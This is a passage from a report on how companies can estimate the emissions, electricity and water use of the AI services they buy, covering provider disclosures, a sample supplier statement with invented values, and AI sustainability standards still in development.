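The provider, or the cloud company that hosts its models, knows which region processes the requests. A provider that moves requests between regions could tell each customer every month what percentage of its requests went to each one. Some buyers can fix the region by contract. Llopis-Garcia accepts a commitment to process requests only in the EU as grounds for using the EU average, which roughly halves the mid-size figure. A promise to store data in the EU is not enough, because the computing may still happen elsewhere.

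Documents about clean power are a separate disclosure. Without certificates that cover the electricity used for inference, a buyer has no basis for a market-based emissions figure.

### Tokens that customers never see

If providers gave every licence customer its token counts by model, customers would not have to assume message lengths. Depending on those assumptions alone, the estimate for the 200-person firm's chat licences ranges from 1.6 to 7.2 kg. The counts would also include hidden reasoning tokens, which buyers now have to guess. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because some products already export token counts on some plans.

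Data on AI built into other software is harder to get, because the vendor would have to pass on data that it may never have sorted by customer. EU law may make it even harder. Under Omnibus I, when customers request data for their own sustainability reports, companies with up to 1,000 employees may refuse to provide anything beyond a closed list, which leaves out Scope 3 emissions. National laws should put this right into effect by 19 March 2027. A small software vendor that buys its AI from another company could then refuse to report the AI's emissions, because they are part of the vendor's own Scope 3. A large customer may have to make the data a condition of the contract.

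### Model development, video and water

Llopis-Garcia's allowance for final training runs depends on a single published token count, for GPT-5-Codex. His mid-size total would rise by 68% if the true lifetime count were a tenth as large, but fall by only 7% if it were ten times as large. Developers could publish the development energy and lifetime tokens of each model, which would settle that count and narrow the range of estimates for all development. Standard-setters would still have to decide whether a buyer should count failed experiments and abandoned models.

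For a company that makes video, the missing video factor could matter more than anything else in the table. The press investigation that Willison summarises found that a five-second clip from an open video model used about 3.4 million joules, or 0.94 kWh. By Llopis-Garcia's factors, the 200-person firm's 18,000 chat messages use about 5.9 kWh in a year, roughly as much as six such clips. Laboratories could measure open image, audio and video models now, and Llopis-Garcia could reuse the rest of his calculation, since only the accelerator energy would change. He also leaves out fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own data, because providers bill it by the job.

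Water estimates need figures for individual data centres. Of the 17 regions for which Llopis-Garcia calculates water use, only 11 have a published figure for on-site water, and his data on the water used by power stations reflect the electricity mix of 2018. His estimate for the 200-person firm rises from 32 to 57 litres a year when it includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. He uses the world average only as an illustration, and advises a firm that doesn't know its region to report water as "not available". Yearly water and electricity figures for every data centre, including leased ones, would fill the gap in on-site data. Estimates of water use at power stations also need an agreed rule for counting reservoir evaporation.

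### Do customers' estimates add up to the provider's total?

GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) reproduces existing guidance that when a supplier's emissions are divided among its products, the shares should add up to 100%. If a factory emits 1,000 tonnes and sells everything it makes to two customers, their shares should total 1,000 tonnes.

According to Llopis-Garcia, no AI provider publishes how much of its reported emissions comes from each customer's use. Customers instead estimate their emissions from the number of tokens they use, and nothing ensures that these estimates add up to the provider's total. He advises companies not to present a token-based figure as the provider's own allocation.

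Users' emissions estimates for GPT-5-Codex could add up to very different totals, depending on the emission factors they choose. At the rate of its first three weeks, the model would serve about 695 trillion tokens a year. If all its users assumed the world-average grid and Llopis-Garcia's token mix for coding agents, their estimates would total about 6,800 tonnes of CO2e with his mid-size factors, 27,000 tonnes with his frontier factors, and 200,000 tonnes with Watershed's defaults, which include training. All three totals would come from published methods applied correctly, and OpenAI has published no total that could show which is closest.

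Cloud dashboards do not fill this gap. Google's dashboard gives each cloud customer a line for the Gemini API, but customers see only their own, so outsiders cannot add the lines up and compare the total with Google's annual report. A published total would also have to be broken down, because it would include free users, who keep no carbon accounts, and the provider's own staff.

A study could test whether the estimates add up:

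1. A provider picks one service that runs in data centres it controls. An auditor reads the electricity meters for that service for a year, including idle machines and cooling.
2. The provider gives the auditor the service's token logs, sorted into paying customers, free users and its own staff.
3. The auditor applies each published method to the logs, as if every user were calculating its own footprint.
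4. The auditor adds up the results and compares them with the meters, first for the whole service and then for each model and region.

The comparison by model matters because errors can cancel out in the total, for example when a method assigns too much energy to chat users and too little to coding agents. A university or company that runs an open model for several departments could make a smaller version of this comparison with its own meter. That would test how fairly a method divides energy between light and heavy users, but not how a large provider runs its machines.

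Buyers sometimes avoid the problem by claiming a share of the supplier's whole footprint based on what they spent, as Yeardley did for Microsoft and Google. The draft Scope 3 rules would forbid this for suppliers with varied businesses, and 91% of the working group members who voted supported the change. The ban would almost certainly cover Microsoft and Google. It might not cover a company that sells little besides access to models, but this is unclear because the GHG Protocol has yet to define a "homogeneous" supplier.

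### A usable supplier statement

A supplier that answered all the questions on BSR's list for buyers would cover most of what a customer needs. The customer can put the answer straight into its accounts only if the statement also matches the units on the bill and the reporting period, gives both carbon methods and has an independent check. This sample uses invented values:

| Field | Sample entry |
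|---|---|
| Service | Text model, version 2, through the programming interface |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
| Tokens used by this customer | 2,000 million uncached input, 6,000 million cached input, 500 million output |
| Electricity per million tokens | 0.20 kWh uncached input, 0.03 kWh cached input, 0.70 kWh output |
| Total electricity | 930 kWh, including whole servers, idle machines and cooling |
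| Region | 70% Virginia, 30% Sweden |
| Emissions from electricity | 206 kg CO2e location-based, 56 kg market-based |
| Servers and buildings | 19 kg |
| Final training runs | 25 kg location-based, 8 kg market-based |
| Total | 250 kg location-based, 83 kg market-based |
| Shown separately, not added | All model development, including the final runs: 280 kg location-based |
| Left out | Provider's offices, internet connection, customer's devices |
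| Water consumed | On site 240 litres in Virginia and 10 in Sweden; 2,400 litres at power stations |
| Allocation | By metered energy; the shares of all users add up to 100% of the service's electricity |
| Assurance | Limited assurance by an independent auditor, covering metering and allocation |

Clean-power contracts account for the whole gap between 250 and 83 kg. A buyer given only the 83 kg figure could not tell whether the model was efficient or the provider had bought a lot of clean power.

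Providers will probably resist including the row for electricity per token because it gives clues about their costs. They could omit it and still give each customer the totals under a confidentiality agreement. One total for a mix of three kinds of token reveals less than three separate rates, but the buyer could no longer predict how caching more text would change its footprint.

One customer has little power to demand such a statement, but a provider has more reason to prepare a standard one if many large customers request the same fields. BSR runs a working group in which companies are exploring shared expectations for AI suppliers.

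### Standards in progress

No standard yet gives buyers emission factors or requires a statement like this one. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (29 May 2026) lists 13 efforts to measure or report AI's use of energy and resources. Only two, Google's and Mistral's, are reports by providers on their own models. The rest are methods and tools.

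The new version of the standard that matters most for company accounts is still years away. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) merges the Scope 3 revision with the other corporate rules into one standard. GHG Protocol expects to hold a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and to publish the standard jointly with ISO, the international standards body, in the fourth quarter of 2028. The Scope 2 revision now follows the same timetable, so its new rules will come later than the 2027 date reported in July. According to KPMG, the European Commission would decide separately whether to adopt the new standard, which could delay its effect on compulsory reports in the EU.

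The draft Scope 3 rules would require companies to split their emissions, including those from AI, by the type of data behind them, which would separate spend-based estimates from more specific ones. Companies would also have to cover at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions. A firm with a few chat licences could leave them out as negligible, but one with hundreds of coding agents might need to estimate the agents' emissions before deciding whether to leave them out.

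The working group has also begun to discuss AI. The slides for GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Technical Working Group Meeting* (2026) in April raise the possibility that AI needs separate, more detailed methods. They place most AI that companies build into software under Category 1, as purchased tokens or services. In the minutes of a March meeting, published by GHG Protocol (2026), one member argued that sellers of digital products should have to count emissions from storage, networks and computing when customers use those products. If the group adopted that idea, more software vendors would have to estimate the footprint of the AI in their products, and customers could ask for the estimates. Both documents record discussions, and the group has not decided either point.

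The Green Software Foundation is further along with its Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) for AI. The measure adds emissions from running a system to a share of those from making its hardware, then divides the total by the number of units of use. The foundation defines one score for providers and another for consumers. For language models, the suggested consumer unit is one token, which suits buyers well. The provider score must include failed training runs and discarded versions, which Llopis-Garcia excludes from his main figure.

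The Green Software Foundation ratified the measure in December 2025. It planned to submit the measure to ISO in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose*, but by the summer it expected to do so "later this year". The foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp* describes a trial with Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens. One of the four could not measure its energy use because its software ran on another company's hardware, and it was unclear which company should supply the data. Businesses that buy tokens have the same problem.

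Other bodies are working on broader methods:

- The International Telecommunication Union approved a life-cycle method for AI systems, L.1801, in February 2026. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), the European counterpart, reached final draft in April. The ITU method needs data from every stage of a system's life, which a customer does not have.
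- ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) is a published overview of possible measures and sets no requirements.
- IEEE, the engineers' association, has been developing a standard called P7100 since June 2024. It would separate AI computing from other work in the same data centre, which a provider would need to do before it could divide emissions among AI customers.
- The European bodies CEN/CENELEC have a draft standard, prEN 18287, with one calculation method and reporting guidelines. It is aimed at companies that use AI as well as those that develop it.
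- France's standards body, AFNOR, offers a general framework, Spec 2314, for measuring AI's impact and making claims that others can verify.

These projects overlap, and experts from ISO, the ITU and IEEE have been trying to coordinate them. They updated their joint document, the Sustainable AI Coalition's *Global approach of standardization* (2026), for the February AI summit in India.
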